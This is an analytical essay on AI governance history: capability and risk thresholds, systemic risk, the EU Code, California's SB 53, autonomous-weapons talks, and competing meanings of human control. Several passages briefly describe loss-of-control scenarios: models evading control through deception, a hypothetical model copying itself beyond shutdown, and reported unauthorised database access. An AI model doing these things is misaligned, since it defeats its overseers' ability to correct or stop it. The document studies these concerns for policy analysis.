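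Anthropic turned the idea into a company rule in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which drew on the Alignment Research Center's work, set out "AI Safety Levels" modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. When a model reaches a dangerous capability, it moves up a level and the company must have stronger safeguards. The policy described a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, again without giving a probability. OpenAI followed with risk levels that included "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind with "critical capability levels".

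*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes these thresholds, which had become fairly specific about abilities by early 2025. Anthropic's third level applied to a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One of Google's applied to a model that could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks at least tenfold. Neither threshold depends on how many people use the model, so the same rules could apply to a developer with a thousand customers and one with a billion.

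Companies can also move their own thresholds. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another company passes a capability threshold without them. One argument for this is that a second dangerous model may add little to the danger from the first. But it lets the least careful developer influence how much risk the others accept.

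In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments published the Seoul commitments, in which 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The text allowed companies to define the thresholds by model capabilities, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as well as by estimates of risk, so a company could keep its promise by publishing the capability thresholds it already had. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* records that ministers from 27 countries and the EU then agreed on the aim of identifying thresholds for frontier AI risks.

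A month after the Seoul summit, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung, all of the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a paper recommending that risk thresholds be used to help choose capability thresholds. Decisions would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are so unreliable. They thought regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds. Governments have since accepted the advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds, but none has set a risk threshold from which companies could derive them.

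### The OECD's survey

In 2024 the OECD and several partner organisations launched a consultation on thresholds. OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* announced it on behalf of an expert group co-chaired by Francesca Rossi, Stuart Russell and Michael Schönstein. One of its questions, according to OECD's *AI Futures*, was whether "AI risk thresholds based on compute power" were appropriate. Compute thresholds are not risk thresholds under the usual definition, since compute is neither a probability nor a harm. The phrase "risk threshold" had evidently come to mean any threshold intended to reduce risk.

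Schuett and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, ran a more careful expert survey with OECD staff that autumn. They invited 379 people, most of them already in the OECD's network of AI experts, to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Another 45 participants answered the public consultation (OECD, 2025).

Schuett and colleagues found general agreement that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. Participants also warned that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds and about the role of compute, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

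The survey is better evidence of what specialists thought than of whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, and acknowledge that their questions may have suggested they were. Schuett had also co-written the paper that supplied the survey's definition of a threshold. The specialists' agreement that companies should not set thresholds alone is more striking, because companies were already doing so. That agreement does not seem to have had much effect on the legal texts of 2025.

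### The EU Code of Practice

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting about a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups. Yoshua Bengio was one of the chairs responsible for the safety chapter, and Anderljung and Marta Ziosi, then an Oxford researcher, were among the vice-chairs.

Companies that sign the code must divide each systemic risk into tiers and decide which tiers are acceptable. They must define the tiers by model capabilities and may add estimates of risk. Elsewhere the code requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the estimate as a score or in words. Companies must therefore still consider probability, but the code no longer uses it as a limit.

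| Text | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation rule | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | At most one in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear guideline | Serious damage to a reactor core | About 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | "Severe risks" | Optional |
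| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | Companies estimate it but need not set a limit |

### Systemic risk, from banks to AI models

The term "systemic risk" has a different history, because it was already in EU law. In banking, it means the risk that a problem at one bank will spread through the whole system. If bank A owes bank B £100 million and B owes bank C the same amount, A's failure may leave B unable to pay C, and C unable to pay its depositors. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, by Philipp Hacker, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Lilian Edwards, traces the term's entry into policy to a 1990 report for the Bank for International Settlements by a committee under Alexandre Lamfalussy, which had studied schemes in which banks offset their debts to one another. An EU directive on payment systems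 used the term in 1998.

The financial crisis of 2008 made the term "systemic risk" famous. The EU created a European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 on the advice of an expert group led by Jacques de Larosière, and defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. The Digital Services Act later applied the term to very large online platforms without defining it. Legislators added it to the AI Act late in the legislative process, after ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to general-purpose models. EU officials could therefore have taken the term from their own earlier laws, and nobody has identified an outside expert who proposed it.

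The meaning of "systemic risk" changed between finance and the AI Act. In finance, the danger comes from the connections between institutions, while in the Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards object that the Act's definition could cover a powerful model that hardly anyone uses, but might exclude a small model on which many hospitals and power grids depend, even though that model could cause a systemic failure in the financial sense. The *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science that Bengio led, uses the term for the effects of widespread use, such as job losses and the concentration of the market in a few companies. Bengio therefore helped to lead two documents that use the term for largely different dangers.

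Carey (2025) goes further in *Regulating Uncertainty*, arguing that the Act makes uncertainty itself a legal category. Legislators did not know what general-purpose models might do, so they created a class for models that might cause serious harm and attached duties to it. They defined high capability by comparison with the best existing models and based the compute threshold on past ones, and the Commission can change both tests. In Carey's view, legislators appeared to decide which risks they wanted to prevent but postponed that decision.

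Much of that decision then passed to the people who wrote the Code of Practice and to the companies that apply it. Carey expects companies to concentrate on risks that engineers can measure. He notes that one draft of the code moved risks to fundamental rights from the main list to a list of further risks for companies to consider. He also finds that the developer of a systemic-risk model has many duties, but a product that another business builds on the model may face little more than transparency rules unless it belongs to one of the Act's high-risk categories.

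Carey is right that the threshold of 10^25 operations does not show which harms matter, but his argument is less convincing as a case against the category. Legislators did not create the uncertainty, and a law that listed exact harms in 2023 might have missed some important ones. The final code also settles part of what he says the Act left open. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess, though it does not set a maximum acceptable level for any of them.

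### California's vetoed bill and the governor's experts

California's legislators, by contrast, put numbers on the harm. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state board would have updated the bill's scope, and outside auditors would have checked compliance. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for repeat offences, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

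Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill, which had divided AI researchers, in September 2024. He argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous, and that the bill ignored where people would use a model. He wanted rules based on evidence, and after the veto he asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for a report.

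The report appeared in June 2025. Anderljung and Bengio were among the reviewers of its draft. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill. They called their approach of published safety practices and outside checks "trust but verify". They advised policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines.

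They argued that the measure used for a threshold should depend on the purpose of the rule. A government that wants to spare startups can count employees, and one that wants to prevent cyberattacks can use test results. The government should also consider how early a developer can know the figure, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. They did not propose a risk threshold or a number of deaths.

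### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, to include requirements that drew on the report. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the bill as codifying companies' voluntary commitments and links to the Seoul text. Newsom signed the bill that September.

The law defines a **catastrophic risk** as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

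- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These figures measure severity only. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths easily meets the casualty test, but regulators and courts must decide whether that chance is "material". In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive attached a probability to the same 50-death threshold. It proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

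The figure of 50 does not come from the governor's experts. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives it as 100, and the committee's September analysis does not explain the change or the choice of $1 billion.

Other parts of the law do show the experts' influence. Legislators excluded harm caused by information that is already publicly available in similar form, which writes the idea of marginal risk into law. They also told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the department to consider how early a developer can determine whether the law applies, how complex that determination is, and its "external verifiability". These are the report's three practical tests, in the same order and partly in the same words.

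AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the law as an attempt to codify the report. That overstates the experts' influence, because the 10^26 threshold, written safety protocols, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster were all in SB 1047 before the group existed. The clearest change after the report was that the law relied on disclosure instead of forbidding dangerous releases. The governor, who had just vetoed the stricter bill, would probably have wanted that change anyway.

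Legislators also removed some of what the experts had recommended. The report had called independent evaluation essential, but late amendments deleted a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies have to meet the full requirements.

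Each of these companies must publish the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it sets those thresholds itself. If it makes a material change to its safety framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Capability thresholds began as voluntary company rules in 2023 and had become a legal duty by 2025.

### New York and Illinois

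The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer would be responsible for harm done by another person only if that person's conduct was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this test narrower than California's.

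New York's March 2026 amendments replaced this with California's language, including "catastrophic risk" and the figure of 50. Illinois legislators also used the term and defined it on a similar scale. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports all three states' emphasis on disclosure, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The Carnegie assessment and California's second report

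In an assessment published by the Carnegie Endowment on 10 November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call California's law, SB 53, a critical first step. They defend it mainly as a way of producing evidence, which eases what is in effect the Collingridge dilemma. They also think California needs better independent evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. They write that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

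Several of them were assessing their own advice. Besides Cuéllar, Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the 2025 state report and the new assessment, Ian Klaus helped write both, and Dawn Song of Berkeley advised on both. They know the law well, so their practical recommendations are worth reading, but their approval of its basic design is not independent evidence that it works.

On 18 November the state published recommendations from a different group, which Newsom had convened by executive order in September. Its members were Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they advised on proposals for the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent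 testing throughout a model's development. Hadfield had reviewed the 2025 draft, and the final report had quoted Nelson on thresholds.

Newsom used the announcement to accuse President Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". But SB 53 also lets companies choose their own thresholds, and Moses (2026) noted in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the day before the announcement, that no Californian law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. If legislators adopt the recommendations, state officials will have to decide how much risk is acceptable and either express it as a probability or give a good reason for not doing so.

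## The meanings of control

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers disasters in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. Diplomats who negotiate over weapons and EU legislators who write rules for recruitment software also want people to stay in control of AI, but they have different dangers in mind. Official texts use the idea in three main senses:

- **Meaningful human control:** a person who knows enough to judge decides on a particular use of force.
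- **Human oversight:** a person can monitor a system in use and override or stop it.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

### Control over a weapon

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A few weeks later the British campaign group Article 36 replied in *Killer Robots* (2013) that this was not enough, because humans set some part of every weapon's mission. An officer who sends out a drone for a month to attack anything shaped like a tank has exercised some control. The Ministry of Defence had written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and that this could be legal.

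Article 36 asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks and listed the minimum requirements. The operator must know enough about the target area, the reason the system picked out a target and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

Article 36 had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012, so it was looking for words to support a policy it already wanted. By Haas's criteria, it was closer to an advocacy network than to an epistemic community. Its phrase "meaningful human control" caught on anyway. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, credited the group with coining the phrase and noted that many states had welcomed it at a UN meeting that May.

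UNIDIR also noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what a person had to control. A commander who approves a plan for a week of fighting controls the operation, but perhaps none of the attacks in it. The word "meaningful" was also bound to be subjective. Some experts wanted a person to make every decision to attack, while others thought a reliable and predictable design gave people enough control.

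The United States already had a rival phrase in a 2012 Pentagon directive, which required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise judgment by choosing a suitable weapon, without watching each attack.

Since 2014 governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a text. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) settled on wording that combined the two vocabularies. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's December 2025 draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The report the group adopted on 4 September 2026 used "control and human judgment". Read strictly, "human" no longer applies to "control". According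 to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of a requirement that systems behave predictably and reliably, a reference to ethics, and a duty for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Tan (2026) lists these deletions in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report that relays the Washington Post's account. The duty to review targets was the closest to Article 36's original demand. Xinhua belongs to the Chinese state, which gains from such a story, but Austria's delegate also complained at a meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the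 High Contracting Parties*.

Other delegates accepted the word "control" but said it committed them to little. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said the word set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia's delegate called human control important for complying with the laws of war but wanted each state to decide what form that control would take.

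In November the treaty's members considered whether to negotiate a binding protocol. According to campaigners' figures in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), 98 states supported this or were open to it. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how "negotiate" became "elaborate" and "protocol" became "instrument" during a night of concessions to Moscow and Washington. The experts now have two more years to draft an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The Red Cross is still asking for "meaningful human control". In terms of the four levels of adoption, governments have adopted the word "control" but not Article 36's definition.

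### Control over a product

The EU's idea of human oversight came from a different set of experts. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to advise it on AI. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. Under the guidelines, a person could provide oversight by being able to intervene in every decision, by monitoring the system and stepping in when necessary, or by deciding when to use the system at all. The experts thought that intervening in every decision was often neither possible nor desirable. Checking every decision a spam filter makes, for example, would take about as much work as sorting the mail by hand. Article 36, by contrast, wanted human control over each individual attack made with a weapon.

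EU legislators made oversight a legal duty in the AI Act. Under Article 14, developers will have to design high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar control. The design must also help these people stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too much. The Act does not apply to military systems.

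The experts' influence is well documented. The Commission asked for their guidelines, which preceded the Act, and legislators named them in its preamble. But the EU might well have required something similar without the experts. Its data protection regulation of 2016 already gave people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. The following year, the national data protection authorities wrote that a "token gesture" of human involvement would not count. The ethics experts seem to have named, and described more fully, a duty that European lawyers already had in mind.

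### Control over advanced AI

AI safety researchers worry about systems that nobody can stop. The British mathematician I. J. Good raised the problem in 1965, when he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Nick Bostrom called this the "control problem" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The phrase "loss of human control" has also had a military meaning. UNIDIR quotes a 2010 statement in which robot arms-control experts applied it to security, lethal force and the conduct of war. They feared that governments would hand decisions about these matters to machines, which is a different worry from machines escaping their makers' control.

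The safety researchers' meaning of "control" reached governments in 2023. In their July paper on frontier AI, Anderljung and colleagues gave "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" as an example of a dangerous capability. President Biden's executive order then defined the models it covered partly by their potential for "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The phrase is unusual enough that the order's drafters probably took it from the paper or from other writing by the same researchers. The shared wording is better evidence of borrowing than the shared figure of 10^26 operations.

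The British government chose misuse and loss of control as the two main risks for the Bletchley summit. In the declaration, governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". "Alignment" is the safety community's word. Paul Christiano, who sat on the board of the British government's taskforce, had argued in 2018 that it should mean an AI system trying to do what its operator wants. He is a plausible source of the wording, but nobody has shown who drafted the sentence. EU legislators then repeated the phrase almost word for word in the preamble to the AI Act, attributing it to "international approaches". The EU text is therefore evidence of Bletchley's influence, but only indirect evidence of the researchers' influence.

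Later texts define loss of control more exactly. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 describes it as hypothetical situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and acknowledges that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. The EU Code of Practice defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Bengio helped to lead both documents, so their agreement is not independent.

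The campaign over weapons and the AI safety community have had some contact, but they do not share a definition of control. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016), a paper for the UN talks by Article 36's managing partner, drew on work with the academic Heather Roff that the Future of Life Institute had funded. The institute also finances research on AI safety, and in 2023 it asked in an open letter, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

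### An operator with ten seconds

Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to UN delegates, contains the useful test case of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, without any other information. Suppose a system searches a city for enemy vehicles. Whenever it finds one, a marker appears on a screen and an operator approves the strike within ten seconds, several hundred times a day. He can refuse a strike or switch the system off.

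An operator may take a positive action each time a system chooses a vehicle as a target, as Article 36 requires. But he does not have meaningful control if he does not know why the system chose the vehicle or who is standing next to it. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control had to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

Under the AI Act, a welfare office can have human oversight on paper even if its clerk spends only ten seconds approving each software recommendation to stop someone's benefits. The software's developer may well have met its duty under Article 14 if the clerk can see the system's limits, reject a recommendation and stop the software. The Act sets no minimum time for a decision. However, the agency that employs the clerk must choose someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, and a court might decide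 that nobody can oversee anything effectively in ten seconds.

Neither the operator nor the clerk has lost control in the EU Code's sense, because either can switch the system off and it does nothing to resist. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop supervising AI systems because they trust them or cannot keep up with them. One hurried clerk would not meet this description, but a country that made most of its important decisions this way might, even if its AI systems always followed instructions.

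A weapon can also have the opposite combination. Some artillery shells search the ground below them for the heat of an engine and strike the first match. Nobody can recall such a shell, so it would fail a test based on monitoring and stopping a system in use. But if the area is small and the search short, the commander can know what else is there and decide whether to fire. Article 36 treated such limits as an important part of human control, while warning that a tractor or a school bus could have the same heat signature as an armoured vehicle.

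| Case | Meaningful human control | Human oversight | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each strike in ten seconds | No, because he knows too little | Arguably yes, because he can refuse or stop the system | No |
| Heat-seeking shell over a small area with no civilians | Possibly, because the commander knows what it can hit | No, because nobody can stop it after launch | No |
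| Research model copies itself to outside computers and nobody can shut it down | Does not apply, since nobody is using force | No | Yes |

A government could therefore ban the ten-second strikes without doing anything about the runaway model, or do the reverse, and describe either policy as keeping humans in control.

### The same words in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure how far governments mean different things by the same words. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, they compared official texts on AI from the EU, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. The examples they name are the AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

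They used **semantic network analysis**, which treats words as points and links those that often appear close together. A window 15 words long slides along the text, and a computer counts which words fall inside it together. It then compares the count with what chance would produce:

score = log₂[*P*(both) ÷ (*P*(first word) × *P*(second word))] ÷ −log₂ *P*(both)

Here *P* is the share of windows that contain the word or words. Suppose "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows and "health" in 50. By chance, they would appear together in about five. If they appear together in 40, eight times as many, the score is 3 ÷ 4.64, or about 0.65. A score of zero means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together.

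In the EU texts the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang also found that the term with the most links was "high risk" in the EU, "risk" in the United States and *anquan* in China. They concluded that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. In their view the three governments are regulating different objects under the same names, so agreeing on principles will not be enough to coordinate their rules.

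The general conclusion is plausible, but some of the figures behind it are weak. A word that appears once falls into 15 successive windows, and in the American texts "robustness" and "reliability" each fall into exactly 15. Each word therefore seems to occur only once, so the finding about American safety may depend on a single sentence. The link between safety and health in the EU is much better supported, with 715 shared windows, though this is partly because the AI Act often lists "health, safety and fundamental rights" together. The American texts also include the now-revoked executive order. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

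They examined "safety" but list no results for "control". Chinese official texts suggest that "control" has a similar problem. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to always remain under human control. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI safety framework that mentioned the risk of AI seeking power and trying to seize control from humans. The second version, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. This use of "control" is close to that of Western safety researchers. Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao had been meeting some of those researchers since 2023. The idea may have spread through these meetings, but they do not show who wrote the framework.

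In Chinese policy, "controllable" also commonly means not dependent on foreign suppliers, as when Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software. A chip can be controllable in this sense even if it runs a model that nobody can shut down.

### Burnham's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree on a core principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems. He was worried mainly about AI that improves itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It has four parts:

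- AI systems do what people want, and people can notice when something goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of malicious users.

The danger Burnham described is loss of control, but stepping in when something goes wrong is closer to human oversight. The published plan does not mention autonomous weapons. In Geneva that September, Britain's delegate had welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, without calling for a treaty.

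Government experts clearly had a part in the announcement. The AI Security Institute, the successor to the 2023 taskforce, had warned Burnham in a letter dated the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the letter. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work on more powerful systems. This resembles Haas's last stage, in which experts advise from inside the government. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, so the institute was not his only source.

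So far the compact is a set of aims, with no definition of control, no measurement and no penalty. This lack of detail may help it. UNIDIR argued in 2014 that meaningful human control might not need a precise definition, since the laws of war already contain undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". Vague wording lets governments sign before they have settled every argument, and critics can then hold them to what they signed. Diplomats in Geneva could not have agreed on any text about control if they had insisted on Article 36's requirements.

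Vague wording causes fewer problems when someone has the authority to settle its meaning later. If a company and a regulator disagree about whether a clerk with ten seconds can oversee a system, European courts can decide. Nobody has that authority over the Geneva text, and the G20 has no court. Turkey has already put a narrow reading of "control" on record.

The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could make Burnham's principle more specific. They might, for instance, require a developer to demonstrate that it can shut a model down, or specify how much time and information a person needs before approving an action. Russia, a G20 member, accepted human control in Geneva on condition that each state choose its form. Without such details, Russia could sign Burnham's principle on the same condition.

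## Conditions for influence

The AI Security Institute wrote to Andy Burnham the day before he called for humans to keep control of AI. Few experts get a hearing that quickly, and many never get one. Political scientists have tried to work out what makes the difference, and their answers fit together into one argument:

1. Officials face a problem they do not understand.
2. They turn to specialists.
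3. The specialists agree with one another, and officials trust them.
4. The specialists arrive before ministers, parties and companies have settled their positions.
5. Their concept fits existing law and is ready to use.

Therefore the government adopts the concept.

Meeting all five conditions does not guarantee that a government will adopt a concept, since it could still refuse because the concept costs too much. Scholars claim only that the conditions make adoption more likely. Meeting all five is still demanding. If each held independently in four cases out of five, all five would hold in only about one case in three.

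Cross collected the conditions that other scholars had proposed, drawing on an earlier summary by Anthony Zito.

| Theme | Experts are more persuasive when | Scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | the issue is new or complex and feels like a crisis | Haas, Radaelli |
| Uncertainty | the issue stays uncertain and matters politically | Radaelli |
| Uncertainty | officials are unhappy with past policy | Hall |
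| Access | they can reach all the top decision-makers | Haas, Drake and Nicolaïdis |
| Access | they foresee what other players will want and do | Richardson |
| Timing | they shape the opening debate, not the final decision | Raustiala |
| Timing | they work on technical detail, not broad political beliefs | Peterson and Bomberg |
| Competition | rival networks are less united or less sure of their aims | Peterson |
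| Competition | members share professional norms and high status | Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith |
| Fit | respected numerical data exist | Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith |
| Fit | the issue concerns nature more than society | Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith |
| Fit | their goals suit the norms of existing institutions | Jordan and Greenway, Sabatier |

William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis studied specialists who persuaded governments to include services in world trade talks, at a time when governments did not yet discuss services as trade. The specialists' influence faded once governments accepted the idea, so experts can lose influence after governments adopt their concepts.

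Cross also predicted that experts face higher barriers when several groups offer conflicting evidence or when changing a policy is expensive. She predicted that governments are more likely to consult security specialists when a security threat suddenly grows, and events in Washington in 2026 support this.

### A forecast from 2020

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), published nearly three years before ChatGPT's release, condensed Cross's list into five factors and asked which would last. Haydn Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and belonged to the community he was writing about, which he defined broadly to include engineers, students and campaigners as well as researchers. The community had already helped to put autonomous weapons on the UN's agenda, and in 2018 protests by Google's staff had led the company to let a Pentagon contract lapse.

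Belfield thought all five factors favoured the community at the time. He expected its access to leaders and its high status to last, and its numerical evidence to improve. He thought its opportunity for influence might shrink as AI became less novel, the terms of debate became more fixed and the subject became more political, but he doubted that the opportunity would disappear. He left open whether the community would stay united.

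Much of this has held up. Researchers kept their access, most visibly in Britain in 2023. A European commissioner had indicated that EU regulation would build on the work of the Commission's expert group, and the AI Act's preamble refers to that group's guidelines. The subject also became more political. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office, and California's SB 1047 divided AI researchers.

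However, Belfield's window opened much wider after ChatGPT made AI seem new again, rather than shrinking steadily. He had allowed for this, writing that technical breakthroughs could keep creating new policy problems. His comparison for autonomous weapons has held up worst. He thought the campaign against them had prospects like those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at a similar stage. Both of those ended in treaties, but governments in Geneva have still not decided whether their text on autonomous weapons will be binding. Belfield had noted one likely obstacle, that nobody would have data on the humanitarian harm until armies used the weapons.

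His forecast was cautious enough that few outcomes could have refuted it. It is most useful as a list of what to watch.

### Why officials listened to the safety community

*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* gives a simpler explanation of the AI safety community's influence, from a British workshop of 13 people. Four of them worked for regulators, so they knew what officials find usable. The participants credited the community's measurable tests, its proposals that fit existing rules, and its recommendations of concrete steps, such as requiring developers to have people attack their models. They conceded that public fascination with human extinction may have helped too.

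The workshop's main example of useful numbers is the testing done by Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). But the government set up the original taskforce before it had any test results, so the tests may explain why officials kept listening but not why they started.

Fitting new rules to existing practice also has a drawback. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that recent AI laws could pass only because legislators built them around the companies' voluntary frameworks. Legislators gave these frameworks legal force but left the content and the checking largely to the companies.

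### The premises against the cases

The table applies the argument to four concepts that governments adopted.

| Premise | Missile defence, 1972 | Ozone, 1987 | Acid rain, 1994 | Compute thresholds, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials were uncertain | Yes, about how Moscow would react | Yes, since forecasts kept changing | Yes, about how much soils could take | Yes, about what the next models could do |
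| They turned to specialists | Yes, Kennedy hired several | Yes, inside and outside government | Yes, each country mapped its own soils | Probably, though no record names an adviser |
| Specialists agreed and had trust | Mostly, against a vocal minority | On the chemistry, not on the amount | Largely | On compute as a filter, less on the number |
| Positions were still open | More in Washington than in Moscow | No, DuPont had resisted for a decade | Partly, after an earlier flat-rate deal | Yes, no AI law set a threshold |
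| The concept was ready and fitted | Launcher counts were, stability was not | Yes, a list of chemicals to cut | Yes, with maps and a model | Yes, developers could calculate it |
| Result | Limits on defences, none on multiple warheads | A 50 per cent cut, then a phase-out | Adopted, with a target governments chose | Adopted in Washington and Brussels |

Uncertainty appears in all four cases, so it cannot explain why some concepts went further than others. Early arrival mattered less than the scholars suggest, since the ozone controls came after a decade of open conflict. How ready a concept was for use in regulation explains the difference better. In 1972, for example, governments limited what they could count and left out much of what the theory of stability required.

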